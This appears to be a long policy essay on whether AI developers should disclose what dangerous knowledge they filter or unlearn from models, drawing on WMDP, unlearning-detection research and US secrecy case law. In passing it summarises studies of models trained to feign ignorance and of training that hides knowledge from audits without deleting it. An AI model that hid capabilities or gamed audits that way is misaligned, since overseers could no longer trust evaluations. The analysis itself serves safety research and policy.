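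Companies have often withheld more, publishing only their approach. In *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2024) reviewed what twelve AI developers had made public about their biological safety tests by March 2024. Anthropic had described its tests in detail but not released the questions. OpenAI had done the same with its research tasks, partly because of information hazards. Half of the developers had published nothing about such tests. Pannu and colleagues suggest that developers share their tests privately with one another and with governments, which would let others benefit from them without creating a public list.

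### What developers say they leave out

Developers say even less about excluded training data. Google writes in its *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) that it filtered the data for these open-weight models to remove "certain personal information and other sensitive data". In that passage, Google gives privacy as the reason and does not mention weapons. OpenAI's documentation for gpt-oss is more specific, though it refers to biosecurity only briefly.

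Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 follows the EU's template. Under the heading on illegal content, Anthropic lists "active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking". It entered "Not applicable" in the optional final space for anything else about data processing, where a developer could name a field that it had excluded. Anthropic's researchers had published their experiment on filtering out weapons knowledge the previous year, but the summary does not show whether the company used such a filter for Opus 5.

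This silence is weak evidence that developers consider disclosure dangerous. Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (*Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons*, 2025) that companies avoid revealing details of pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. If she is right, developers would be nearly as quiet about filters unrelated to weapons. Some of the missing details would also be of little use to an attacker because they don't reveal which subjects are dangerous. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), developers often omit how much data they filtered and how much computing power they used to do it, which makes results hard to compare.

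The Arc Institute, an American research organisation, and the chip company NVIDIA have been more open about Evo 2, their model trained on genetic sequences instead of text. ScienceBlog reports that the team excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi, from the training data and then verified that this had the intended effect. Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025) announced that the team was sharing its training data and code, so outsiders can check the exclusion.

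Disclosing this simple rule is very safe. Everyone already knows that some viruses are dangerous to people, and the rule doesn't reveal which ones the team fears most, because that one rule covers everything the team left out, including viruses that infect only mushrooms.

The exclusion may be less secure than the announcement suggests. The developers of the first Evo model had made the same exclusion, but Pannu and colleagues report that other scientists undid it within weeks by training the model further, and conclude that it did little to reduce real-world risk. Announcing the exclusion can hardly have helped those scientists, since anyone who tried to use the model on those viruses would soon have noticed the gap.

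### Whether a proxy outlines the danger beside it

The WMDP paper divides biology into six subjects and gives the number of questions on each, which shows where its authors thought the risk lay. This outline adds little to the categories of worrying biological capabilities in a 2018 report from the US National Academies. Pannu and colleagues reproduce those categories with notes on how AI might advance each one.

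Pannu and colleagues want AI tests to be built around such general capabilities rather than lists of particular organisms. They argue that such lists adapt badly to new technology and can give people an unwarranted sense of security. Neither reason concerns attention hazards, but a general capability also gives attackers less specific guidance than a named organism, so in this case the better test may also be safer to publish.

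The individual WMDP questions are more specific and could add more, but much of their content was already easy to get when they were published. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4, then available to any paying OpenAI customer, answered 82.2% of the biology questions correctly. Someone who knew what to ask could have asked a chatbot for the answers. The benchmark would therefore help an attacker mainly through its selection of questions.

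That selection may have become more valuable since. To get harmful text for testing their classifiers, Chen and colleagues gave WMDP questions to a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful, and used its answers. Reviewers had judged the questions safe to publish, but a capable and compliant model could turn them into examples of what Anthropic wanted to filter out. An attacker with such a model might not need the list. Still, the reviewers made their decisions in 2024, when the open-weight models anyone could download were much weaker.

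The reviewers also examined the questions one at a time, but a thousand questions that each lie just outside the sensitive zone might together mark its edge more clearly than any one of them does. However, Li and colleagues did not distinguish their deliberate omissions from everything else the benchmark happens not to cover. A reader who finds no questions on a subject usually cannot tell whether the experts thought it too dangerous, thought it too dull or simply forgot it. An itemised removal list would resolve that uncertainty by showing which omissions were deliberate.

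None of these studies reports anyone using WMDP to choose a weapon or plan an attack. This is only weak reassurance, because people can download the questions without saying why, and an attacker would have no reason to mention them afterwards. The benefits are much easier to observe, since researchers publish their results. O'Brien and colleagues describe the benchmark as widely used for testing safeguards, and Chen and colleagues measured Anthropic's filter with it, although a company of that size could have paid for private questions. The biology forget set is the only part of the release that requires readers to register, so there should at least be a record of who has asked for it.

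## Detectable traces of removal inside a model

Keeping a removal list private achieves little if anyone who examines the released model can work out what the developer removed. Unlearning can leave traces because it alters a finished model, much as blacking out a name in an archived document leaves a black bar on the page.

An observer might use such marks to answer any of three questions:

- Did someone alter this model to remove knowledge?
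- Did the forget set include this particular text?
- What did the developer remove, if the observer has no candidate in hand?

In the library with 20 banned books among 10,000, a reader might ask whether the librarians have banned anything, whether they have banned the book in his hand, or which books they have banned. Only the full set of titles would replace a published list, and it contains far more information than the answer to either of the other questions. The first question takes one yes-or-no answer. There are about 2^205 ways to choose 20 books from 10,000, so identifying the banned set takes about 205 yes-or-no answers, even if every answer is correct and the reader chooses his questions perfectly.

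### Whether someone altered the model

In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) tested whether unlearned models can be distinguished from the originals. They succeeded with over 90% accuracy, even using questions unrelated to the removed knowledge, so an observer doesn't need to guess the subject first. Unlearning was easier to detect in larger models. The signs were clearest inside the model, but they also appeared in its written answers. According to their conference slides, Chen, Pal and colleagues used WMDP as the knowledge to forget, so the result covers the kind of removal that safety researchers practise.

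In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) found something similar in models that hide knowledge instead of losing it. They made models feign ignorance of harmless topics such as athletes or cities. When they did this by retraining, a detector identified the altered models with over 95% accuracy, even though it had not been trained on that model or topic. When they only instructed a model to feign ignorance, detection was much less reliable, and it fell to chance on models with more than 70 billion parameters.

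Ashok and colleagues also think it unclear whether such detectors pick up the removal itself or the damage it does. Their retrained models wrote less fluently and repeated themselves more. If the detectors pick up this damage, gentler removal methods might leave much less to find.

If unlearned models are rare, most of the models flagged by a test that is right 90% of the time will be ordinary ones. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 models have undergone unlearning and that the test misclassifies 10% of each kind. It will flag 9 of the 10 unlearned models and 99 of the 990 ordinary ones.

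An attacker gains little from detecting that a model has had knowledge removed, because developers who do this for safety have often disclosed it themselves, and some have named the field the knowledge came from.

### Whether the forget set included a given text

Someone may be able to tell what a developer targeted for removal even after the model stops giving out that information. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested this on 258 models and four unlearning methods, and identified items in the forget set (the data chosen for removal) with up to 99% accuracy. They warn that this could expose the internal policies of a model's creators, which a developer with a private removal list wants to protect.

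The same four researchers give more detail in a longer account, *FUMA*, by Mou, Deepak and colleagues. In the main experiments they removed a single fact about an invented author or a public figure. They then gave the observer five questions and asked which one the model had unlearned. Success depended heavily on what else the observer had:

| What the observer could examine | Questions to choose from | Correct first choice | Chance |
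|---|---|---|---|
| The model's outputs | 5 | 15–23% | 20% |
| The weights, with a general test | 5 | 35–41% | 20% |
| The weights, with a test suited to how the researchers had stored their changes | 5 | 99% | 20% |
| The same, with every question in the benchmark as a possibility | 2,878 | 90% | 0.03% |

The 99% figure therefore applies to an observer who has the model's weights and a test that fits the way the model was altered. Changes made differently might be harder to detect. The main experiments also used only one of the four unlearning methods, on one fairly small model.

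Removal for safety usually covers far more than one fact, which probably makes it easier to detect. When Mou and colleagues removed 20 facts on the same topic instead of one, the gap between the right question and its closest rival grew about twentyfold. Chen, Pal and colleagues report that a model's outputs could reveal whether given data was in the forget set. Keeping the weights private therefore probably makes detection harder, but may not prevent it when a developer has removed a whole field.

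### Why confirming a guess does not supply a list

In all these tests, the observer starts with a set of candidates. Even the search through 2,878 questions was limited to a benchmark that contained the right one. The test also assumed that the researchers had removed exactly one of the candidates. If an observer started with five wrong candidates, the test would still favour one of them, and the observer would have no list of what was removed to check it against.

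Errors also add up as the number of candidates grows. Suppose the reader in the library has a device that recognises banned books but is wrong 1% of the time. If he checks all 10,000 books, it will flag about 120, of which about 20 are banned. This still helps him a great deal, since he would now open about six books on average to find a banned one, compared with 476 without the device. An easy and accurate way to confirm guesses can therefore come close to supplying a list for someone who already has a complete catalogue.

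Dangerous knowledge has no such catalogue. A person who could list good candidates in a hazardous part of virology would already know most of what they could learn from a removal list. Confirmation could still help someone with several ideas and no way to choose among them, but it wouldn't help a novice who doesn't know where to start.

Chen, Pal and colleagues warn of "a new risk of reverse-engineering forgotten information" once someone has recognised a model as unlearned, provided that person has a query to put to the model. Their warning fits an observer with a guess better than one with no idea what to look for. Later work has begun to weaken that distinction. *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) reports identifying, in benchmark tests, much of what researchers had removed without having the forget set.

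Unlearning often suppresses knowledge without erasing it, as Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, so a trace of removal may point to knowledge the model still holds. However, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* describes one case of seemingly irreversible forgetting.

### Whether filtering leaves comparable traces

Filtering removes data before training, so there is no later change to the model for an observer to detect. Apart from whatever the filter missed, a filtered model is close to one retrained without the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term “Machine Unlearning” Is Overused in LLMs*, call such a retrained model the original baseline for unlearning.

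No published study appears to have tested directly whether filtering leaves traces like those of unlearning. The nearest evidence concerns documents that were used to train a model. In *A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) tried to identify individual training documents while wrongly flagging only 1% of unused documents. They identified 15.6% of the scientific papers from one model's pretraining and 53.5% of the medical questions and answers that they had used to train another model further. They suggest that a document leaves only a weak signal if it contributes to few of the updates to a model's weights.

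If including a paper in pretraining leaves such a faint trace, excluding it should hardly leave a clearer one. This is an inference, and it may hold only for single documents. Niu and colleagues had much more success with whole collections. When half the papers in a collection of 100 came from the training data, they could tell almost every time that the collection differed from unused papers, even though they could identify fewer than a tenth of the papers involved. A filter that removes an entire field might also be detectable in aggregate.

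The most obvious sign that a model's training data was filtered is ignorance of the filtered subject, but a poor score on a virology exam has many possible explanations. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one scored 50% on WMDP's biology questions, so even a model from which nothing had been withheld got half the answers wrong. The same score would be more suspicious in a model that did very well on every neighbouring subject. Their filtered models also showed no loss of unrelated abilities, so they have less of the general damage that might make unlearned models recognisable.

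Someone could run the missing test on the matched filtered and unfiltered models that O'Brien and colleagues released. However, matched versions can be a problem when the missing data is sensitive. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* reports that letting outsiders query both the original model and the version without certain data can expose that data, even if the second version was retrained from scratch.

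### What the same traces offer an auditor

If filtering does leave fewer traces, a developer's claims about it will be harder to check. *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (2025) points out that European rules call for developers to describe their filtering methods but do not require independent audits, so faults may go unnoticed. The paper is about copyright, but the same problem applies to a developer's claim to have filtered out weapons knowledge.

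Unlearning gives an auditor more to examine. Checking claimed removals is already a research field, and *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) surveys its methods. Mou and colleagues list both auditors and adversaries as possible users of a test like theirs.

An auditor has a large advantage over an attacker, because the developer can share the forget set in confidence. The auditor then only has to confirm the items on it, which current tests do much better than finding them without a list. The developer of a closed model can also give the auditor the weights while everyone else sees only outputs. In the experiments on single facts, results were nearly certain with the weights but little better than guesses with outputs alone. Ashok and colleagues want auditors to have the weights of new models for a related reason: a model can contain knowledge that questioning alone doesn't reveal.

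*ForgetMark* (2026) proposes targeted unlearning as a hidden fingerprint for a model. The owner, like an auditor, knows what is missing and can look for it, while other people have no reason to. With an open-weight model, attackers have the weights too, so the forget set is the auditor's main advantage.

An auditor also needs to know whether the removal worked, and signs of an alteration can't show this. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Measure, Don't Optimize*, examined 398 public models that researchers had altered to forget facts about invented authors. They measured how accessible those facts remained inside each model, on a scale where 0 matches a model that never learnt them and 1 matches the original model. The median was 0.69, and the facts were more accessible in 85% of the altered models than in the model that had never learnt them. Results varied widely across the eight removal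 methods, and the median for one method was 0.

The score helped predict how fast and how fully a model would recover its forgotten knowledge under further training, but not which facts would return. An auditor could therefore publish a warning that a developer's removal was shallow without telling attackers which subject to pursue.

Such a score is reliable only while developers don't train against it. When Song and colleagues trained models to score well, the scores improved but more of the knowledge came back afterwards. The training had hidden the knowledge from the test instead of deleting it. A developer could do this without intending to cheat, by treating a good audit score as the goal.

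Auditors who have both the altered model and its predecessor may also be able to check particular topics. *Watch the Weights* (2025) reports detecting, with up to 95.42% accuracy, when an unlearned model was dealing with an erased topic, and suggests that its method could help with audits before release. As with the other tests, the method may be less accurate on a commercial model than on models that researchers altered themselves.

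Some audits can also make a successful removal look like a failure. Feng, Xu and colleagues found in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* that certain tests put substantial new information into the model, so the tests may teach the model the knowledge they then detect. Chen, Szyller and colleagues showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* that a strong auditor using one popular kind of test could get any information out of a model. An auditor who relied on that test could accuse a developer of failing to remove knowledge the model never had.

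## The mosaic effect: harmless pieces that reveal more together

Topic lists, filter terms and removal traces each reveal a little about what a developer removed, and a persistent reader can combine them. Pieces of information that are harmless separately can reveal something sensitive when combined, which is called the mosaic effect. In 1982, for example, a federal court let the US Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it had supplied to the doctors who treat members of Congress. The records named no patients, but according to the U.S. Department of Justice, the court reasoned that someone who knew what the drugs were for could work out intimate details of patients' care. An appeals court largely disagreed the next year because it saw only a "mere possibility" that anyone would learn a particular patient's condition.

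A mosaic needs at least two pieces, unlike an attention hazard, which needs only one pointer. Suppose a library holds 10,000 books, 20 of them banned. One librarian mentions that all the banned books are on the third floor, which holds 1,000 books. Another mentions that they all have red covers, as 1,000 of the library's books do. Either remark alone cuts the average search for one banned book from 476 books to 48. A reader who hears both opens about six, because only about 116 books are both red and on the third floor if colour and floor are otherwise unrelated. A third, equally vague clue would bring the average below two, almost as good as having the exact list.

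American lawyers also use the term "mosaic theory" for an argument about police surveillance. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), the police had tracked a suspect by GPS for four weeks. According to *A Shattered Looking Glass*, five Supreme Court justices showed sympathy for the idea that people can reasonably expect privacy in a large body of information even if they can't expect it in each piece. That theory would limit what the government may collect about people, whereas in secrecy law the government uses the mosaic effect to justify withholding information about itself.

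### From watchlists to a rule on compilations

The federal appeals court in Washington set out the secrecy argument in *Halkin v. Helms* (1978). Twenty-seven people and organisations that had opposed the Vietnam War sued the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. The NSA had searched its intercepts for words and names on "watchlists", which at one time or another included about 1,200 Americans. The plaintiffs wanted the agency to say whether it had acquired their messages, and argued that this alone would not expose its methods.

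The court called this argument naive because a foreign government that had corresponded with several of the plaintiffs could compare whose messages the NSA had and had not acquired, and might then work out which lines the agency monitored. Judge Robb compared intelligence work to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of seemingly innocuous pieces. He quoted *United States v. Marchetti*, a 1972 decision in which another appeals court reasoned that a fact that looks trivial to the uninformed may matter greatly to someone with a broad view. The same passage describes courts as ill-equipped to judge such matters, so from early on the mosaic argument included a reason for judges not to examine it closely.

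In *CIA v. Sims* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that just two pieces of information could together reveal a secret. Two requesters had sought the names of the researchers and institutions that had worked on MKULTRA, a CIA programme on controlling human behaviour. They used the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which entitles the public to government records unless one of nine exemptions applies. The CIA named 59 institutions that had agreed to be identified, but withheld the names of the others and of all 185 individual researchers. The Court allowed this because someone who already knew about the research could deduce a researcher's identity from the name of his university.

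Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in December 2009, allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standards for classification and that the individual items do not reveal. Those standards require an official to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The rule also affects what the public can obtain, because FOIA's first exemption protects properly classified information, as the U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* (2004) explains.

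The order's test is useful for removal lists, although the order does not govern what private AI developers publish about their own models. Every subject on such a list might appear in a textbook, but the list also shows that a developer singled out all of them, which is an additional association. The test also requires a separate judgment about whether revealing that association would cause any damage.

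### The list of detainees

Judges have argued most fully about the mosaic effect in a case over a list of names. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government questioned more than a thousand people. It detained over 700 for immigration offences, 134 on federal criminal charges and an undisclosed number as material witnesses, to secure their testimony. The press reported that officials were mistreating some detainees. In October 2001, public interest groups requested the names of all the detainees and their lawyers, along with the dates and places of arrest, detention and release. The Justice Department named the people facing criminal charges but withheld most of the other information requested.

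The department defended this decision in *Center for National Security Studies v. U.S. Department of Justice* (D.C. Circuit, 2003) with sworn statements from two senior officials. They feared that terrorists would use the information to intimidate witnesses, plant false evidence and map the course of the investigation. The last of these fears relied on the mosaic effect, since one name might mean nothing while the whole list would show where investigators had been looking. The trial judge, Gladys Kessler, had rejected the mosaic argument. She held that the exemption for law enforcement records required the department to assess each disclosure individually, so a mosaic could not justify withholding every name. She ordered the department to release the names but let it keep the dates and places secret.

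On 17 June 2003 the appeals court overturned her order by two votes to one. Judge David Sentelle, writing for the majority, reasoned that al-Qaeda would generally know where its members had been in September 2001. By comparing that with a complete list, it could see where the investigators had concentrated and which of its members they had found or missed. The plaintiffs argued that terrorists probably already knew who was in custody. Sentelle replied that official confirmation would still be valuable, and that al-Qaeda might not know about a member whom the government had held briefly, released and kept under surveillance.

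Sentelle did not think the government had weakened its case by publicly naming several detainees, because a few names do not make a composite picture. He also let the government withhold the names of the detainees' lawyers, since reporters could contact the lawyers and rebuild the list of detainees from their answers. He thought judges were in "an extremely poor position" to second-guess counterterrorism officials on these matters.

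Judge David Tatel dissented. He had no doubt that the government could properly withhold some of the information, but one of its officials had conceded that some detainees knew nothing useful. Tatel asked what terrorists could learn from the name of someone they had never heard of. Sentelle had suggested that such a person might belong to the same mosque as a hijacker. Tatel answered that an official should say so under oath if that was the concern.

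Tatel also doubted that the list would give a true picture of the investigation. If the government had detained two people in Detroit and questioned a thousand in Chicago, a list of detainees would make Detroit look like the centre. The request also covered several kinds of information, some more useful to terrorists than others. Places of arrest might well show how investigators worked, but the government gave no reason for withholding dates of release. Combined with the dates of arrest, these would show how long it had held each person. The public also needed to piece together information in this way, to find out whether officials were breaking the law.

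Tatel would have sent the case back so that the government could divide the detainees into categories and explain the danger of naming those in each, privately to the judge if necessary. He was concerned about abuse, and earlier that month the Justice Department's inspector general had found "significant problems" with the detentions, according to *Anonymous Detentions Ruled Legal* in The Nation, one of the plaintiffs. *Case for detainee names brought to Supreme Court* (2003), from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that the plaintiffs took the case to the Supreme Court. The Court declined to hear it in January 2004.

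Tatel's argument about evidence was stronger, since the majority supplied explanations that the officials had not given. But Sentelle's point about completeness is serious and also applies to removal lists. A complete list, unlike a sample, shows what its author missed as well as what he found. A developer could also adopt Tatel's remedy by sorting its entries into groups and withholding only the groups whose danger it can explain.

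### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the US government sued to stop *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little training in physics, had pieced the article together from published sources, interviews and tours of government plants, without access to classified documents. The government argued that the article contained secret concepts, and that the law protected these even if Morland had worked them out himself.

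Judge Robert Warren temporarily banned the article in March 1979. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster by sparing it some failed approaches. He did not believe the article was enough to build one, since that takes a large industrial base and many skilled scientists. Like the list of banned books, it would mainly save searching. Warren considered even a small chance of contributing to nuclear war worse than a temporary restriction on the press.

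The lawsuit made a little-known magazine's article national news. An amateur's theory about the bomb would normally deserve little trust, but the lawsuit showed readers that government experts thought Morland's was close enough to the truth to suppress. Other people began looking for the secret. One of them, a computer programmer named Chuck Hansen, set out his own account in a long letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper printed the letter on 16 September, and the government dropped the case the next day. *The Progressive* published Morland's article that November.

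Nobody has shown that the article helped any country build a weapon, though a government that had used it would be unlikely to say so. The case is better evidence of how hard it is to keep an idea secret once its pieces are public. Suppressing Morland's arrangement of those pieces could not stop Hansen from making his own.

### Pozen's criticism

David Pozen, then a law student, traced the argument's history in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, which the Yale Law Journal published in 2005. He accepts that the mosaic effect is real but objects to how agencies had used it, especially after September 2001. Almost any fact could become important when combined with another, so an agency can make the argument about any record it wants to withhold. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, he spoke of the theory's "limitless character". The claims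 agencies make are also usually unfalsifiable, because an agency need not identify the other pieces or show that an enemy has them, and a requester can't prove that no such pieces exist.

Charles Davis, who studies government secrecy, put the complaint more bluntly when he told Defense Media Network that officials only have "to tell a good story". In *The Mosaic Theory*, Jaffer (2010) says the theory is uncontroversial as a statement of fact but becomes controversial when someone uses it to justify secrecy.

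The government's best reply is that explaining exactly how an enemy would combine a record with others could complete the mosaic, so the explanation may be more dangerous than the record. Intelligence officials also see many more sources than a judge, who sees only the case at hand, and they know more about what the enemy already has. This argument is a good reason not to publish the explanation, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a judge, since courts already examine secret statements in private, as the judges in *Halkin* did.

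Pozen proposes limiting mosaic claims through closer scrutiny by the courts. He thinks judges should defer to officials' expertise without giving up their own role, and in the interview he pointed to a case in which a court had rejected a mosaic claim. As Tatel's dissent shows, such scrutiny could require officials to give sworn reasons for withholding each category of information and to release whatever those reasons don't cover.

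Courts seem to have done little of this. Perlin (2020) graded agencies' submissions in cases about classified records and found that courts upheld the government's claims despite substandard submissions 76.2% of the time. Better submissions made no statistically significant difference to the outcome. The figure covers all kinds of national security claims, not just mosaic claims, but it suggests that an agency risks little by explaining itself badly. An AI developer that withholds a removal list usually risks even less, because no judge will ask for its reasons.

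### Combining what AI developers publish

So far, developers' disclosures reveal little more together than they do separately, because they mostly repeat one another. OpenAI named biosecurity as the main target of its filter for gpt-oss, Evo 2 was trained without viruses that infect animals, plants and fungi, and the WMDP benchmark has questions on several areas of biology. Someone who put these together would conclude that developers worry about viruses, which was already well known.

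More detailed disclosures could combine in less obvious ways. Suppose a developer hides 20 banned titles among 380 harmless ones, so that a reader must open 19 books on average to find a banned one. For the next version of its model, it publishes the same 20 titles among 380 new harmless ones chosen at random. Only about 14 harmless titles will appear on both lists. A reader who keeps only the titles that appear on both will have about 34, 20 of them banned, and will need to open fewer than two on average to find a banned one. Two developers who published such lists independently would have the same problem, even if each had judged its own list safe.

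The protection would last longer if the developer reused the same harmless titles or named only the section of the library each time. But changes to even a broad description can reveal information. If a developer adds one subject between two versions, readers may suspect that a test or an incident prompted the addition, and the subject stands out more than it would have in a longer list published all at once.

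Developers may not notice this because they review each publication separately. The US government overlooked a similar risk with Data.gov, its public collection of official data. Marion Royal, the site's programme director, said nobody had considered the mosaic effect when it opened in 2009, according to Route Fifty's *Worried about security?* (2014).

AI speeds up at least some of this combining. For instance, O'Brien and colleagues used a language model on 15,231 papers to build their substitute for WMDP's unpublished word list. A person taking ten minutes per paper would have needed about 2,500 hours, well over a year of full-time work. However, the researchers knew what kind of list they wanted and already had the right papers. An attacker trying to infer a withheld subject from scattered documents would have a harder task, and no published study appears to have measured how much AI helps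 with it.

### What would make a mosaic claim testable

The FBI once ran a test of this kind, "Operation Mosaic", which its director, William Webster, described in a speech in 1981 and an article in 1982. Gradecki (2016) requested the FBI's records of the test in *Operation Mosaic*, and wrote that the bureau had examined documents it had already released and concluded that someone could combine them to identify an informant or learn details of an investigation. Gradecki added that no results had become public. The FBI replied that it had found no relevant documents.

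Another researcher, Ryan Shapiro, got slightly further. He asked the FBI for records about the mosaic theory and for records of how it had handled his requests. The FBI told him it had no records of the first kind, but in response to the second request it gave him an internal spreadsheet that listed 28 files as relevant or possibly relevant to a search for "mosaic study". In December 2019, the D.C. Circuit found the FBI's explanations inadequate in *Shapiro v. United States Department of Justice* and sent the case back. The judges remarked that the FBI might not have had to release the spreadsheet. Shapiro had shown that the mosaic effect is real by using it against the FBI, but the results of the FBI's own test remained unknown.

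A developer could test for the mosaic effect before publishing a document. It would first privately record the fact it fears readers will infer, the public pieces they would need and the kind of reader who could do it. It would then give one group of testers everything already public and a second group the same material plus the new document. Neither group would know the sensitive fact beforehand. If the second group found it no more often than the first, the document would probably add little risk for readers of that kind. If the second group found it much more often, the developer would have evidence for withholding the document, and could publish the scores without revealing the fact.

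Using language models as some of the testers would make it affordable to repeat the comparison many times and to try removing one detail at a time. A model's failure to connect the pieces would be weaker evidence than a success, because a more capable model or a specialist might still connect them. The result would also hold only for the pieces public on the day of the test. Another developer's disclosure a month later could supply a missing piece, so developers who test their own documents would still need to know what others plan to publish.

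## Government secrecy: when a list of withheld records gives the secret away

American courts have required government agencies to write something close to a removal list since 1973. An agency that refuses to release records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) normally has to produce a Vaughn index, which lists each item it is withholding and why. Agencies sometimes object that the index would itself reveal the secret, so courts have had to decide when an agency may disclose less.

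### Why courts demanded a list

Robert Vaughn, a law professor, asked the Civil Service Commission for its evaluations of how federal agencies managed their staff. The commission refused, claiming that three FOIA exemptions covered the documents as a whole. Its only evidence about their contents was a statement by one of its officials that, in his opinion, they were exempt.

In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), Judge Wilkey found this inadequate because Vaughn, who had never seen the documents, could hardly deny that they contained private information about employees. A judge could read them privately, but they probably ran to many hundreds of pages, and nobody with an interest in disclosure would be there to point out what the judge had missed.

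The old procedure also encouraged agencies to claim exemptions too broadly. They lost little by refusing a request, and the more material they withheld, the harder it was for a court to check. An agency could show the judge a few passages that were clearly exempt and hope he would accept the rest. Wilkey therefore required agencies to divide large documents into parts, state which parts they were withholding and link each one to a specific reason. In 1979 the D.C. Circuit restated the rule that the index must cover everything withheld in whole or in part and explain which exemption applies.

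Wilkey thought an agency could ordinarily list the records it withheld without compromising its secrets. He was probably right about staff evaluations, since an entry such as "pages 12 to 15, an employee's medical history, withheld for privacy" doesn't reveal the illness.

### When the list is the secret

Such an entry is riskier when the record's existence is itself sensitive. Cherif Bassiouni, a law professor who worked on human rights, asked the CIA for every document that mentioned him. The agency admitted having some but refused to describe them. In *Bassiouni v. Central Intelligence Agency* (2004), Judge Easterbrook explained how a bare list could expose an informant. If the documents' dates clustered, a reader could see when the CIA had learnt something and might work out who had told it. Gaps in the list would also show what the agency had overlooked. Because anyone can make a FOIA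 request, the CIA would have to give North Korea's secret police the same information it gave Bassiouni if they asked for it.

Easterbrook repeated the mosaic argument and added that if the CIA answered most requests and refused only when a subject was sensitive, every refusal would identify a sensitive subject. The CIA can avoid this only by refusing harmless requests as well.

Selective silence can reveal a lot, as the library with 20 banned books among 10,000 shows. Suppose the librarian won't publish the list but will answer questions about single titles. She says "not banned" about permitted books and "I can't discuss that" about banned ones. A reader who asks about books at random will get his first refusal after about 476 questions on average. That takes eight hours at a minute per question, compared with 476 hours if he had to open each book and spend an hour on it. He would learn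 nothing from her answers if she refused to discuss all titles, banned or not.

### From a full index to no answer at all

In *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*, Judge Garland (2013) described a range of agency replies between a full index of withheld records and silence. The closer a reply is to silence, the less the public learns and the fewer ways it has to catch a false claim.

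| What the agency gives | What the public learns | When courts accept it | How an agency could abuse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itemised index | Which documents it is withholding, and why | In the usual case | Describe documents too vaguely for anyone to challenge |
| Index by category | What kinds of documents it is withholding | If the categories are distinct enough for a court to check the exemptions | Put harmless documents in the same category as sensitive ones |
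| Index for the judge alone | That the agency has given the judge a list | If a public one would compromise legitimate secrets | Make claims that no opponent can answer |
| "No number, no list" | That it has at least one document | In unusual circumstances, with a particularly persuasive sworn statement | Hide thousands of documents behind an admission that it has some |
| Glomar response | Nothing, not even whether documents exist | If confirming or denying their existence would itself cause harm that an exemption covers | Refuse to admit what everyone already knows |

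Agencies can also combine these replies, for instance by itemising most documents and refusing to describe one small group. Some agencies explain the reason for each category once and then mark each document with the relevant code, according to FOIA Wiki's *Vaughn Indices*.

The Glomar response takes its name from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship the CIA used in the early 1970s to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine from 16,500 feet down in the Pacific. The attempt only partly succeeded, according to the National Archives' *"Neither Confirm Nor Deny" Before the Glomar Explorer*. After the story leaked in 1975, the journalist Harriet Phillippi requested the CIA's records of its efforts to persuade news organisations not to report it. The agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny having any.

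In *Phillippi v. Central Intelligence Agency* (1976), Judge Wright accepted that a court might have to consider such a claim in private. Because the agency had not admitted that any documents existed, a court could examine only its secret explanation for refusing. But he ruled that the agency must first explain itself publicly in as much detail as possible and let Phillippi challenge the explanation. Judge MacKinnon dissented, arguing that Congress had already exempted the CIA from laws requiring it to disclose what its staff do, and that the majority would make the agency reveal top secret information in order to protect that information.

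In May 1977 the Carter administration acknowledged the CIA's role, as the D.C. Circuit later recounted. The government had already had to retreat from its original position because of its own disclosures in a Los Angeles tax case. But it stayed silent about the rest of the operation, and a Glomar response can leave outsiders unsure of the details long after they have learnt the main fact. Bennett (2024) describes how some news outlets reported that the ship had recovered only certain items, while others reported that it had raised the whole submarine. In 1981 an appeals court wondered whether the ship had some third purpose that was still secret.

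In the case that Garland decided, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had asked the CIA in January 2010 for records about using drones to kill particular people. The agency gave a Glomar response because an answer would show whether it had an "intelligence interest" in drone strikes. A CIA director had described the strikes' precision to an audience in 2009, and President Obama had discussed the strikes publicly by the time of the appeal. Garland refused to endorse "a fiction of deniability that no reasonable person would regard as plausible".

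The CIA then switched to a "no number, no list" reply, as Lawfare reported. The ACLU (2013) objected that only the most extraordinary circumstances could justify such a reply. The trial court ruled for the CIA in June 2015, according to a later ACLU (2015) brief. But in a similar case in New York, the federal appeals court (the Second Circuit) held in 2014 that the government had not adequately justified either kind of reply. It told the CIA and the Defense Department to give the trial judge indexes to inspect privately.

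The judges disagree about how much the last two rows of the table differ. Easterbrook called the replies legally identical, because details could expose a source and neither reply gives any. Garland saw a material difference, because an agency may be unable to plausibly deny that it has documents but still have good reason not to describe them. Garland's view fits the drone case better, since it was obvious that documents existed but not what they contained. But Easterbrook was right that courts should not punish partial openness. He wrote that "there would be no smidgens" of disclosure if admitting to one document obliged the CIA to list them all.

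### Redactions that readers can compare

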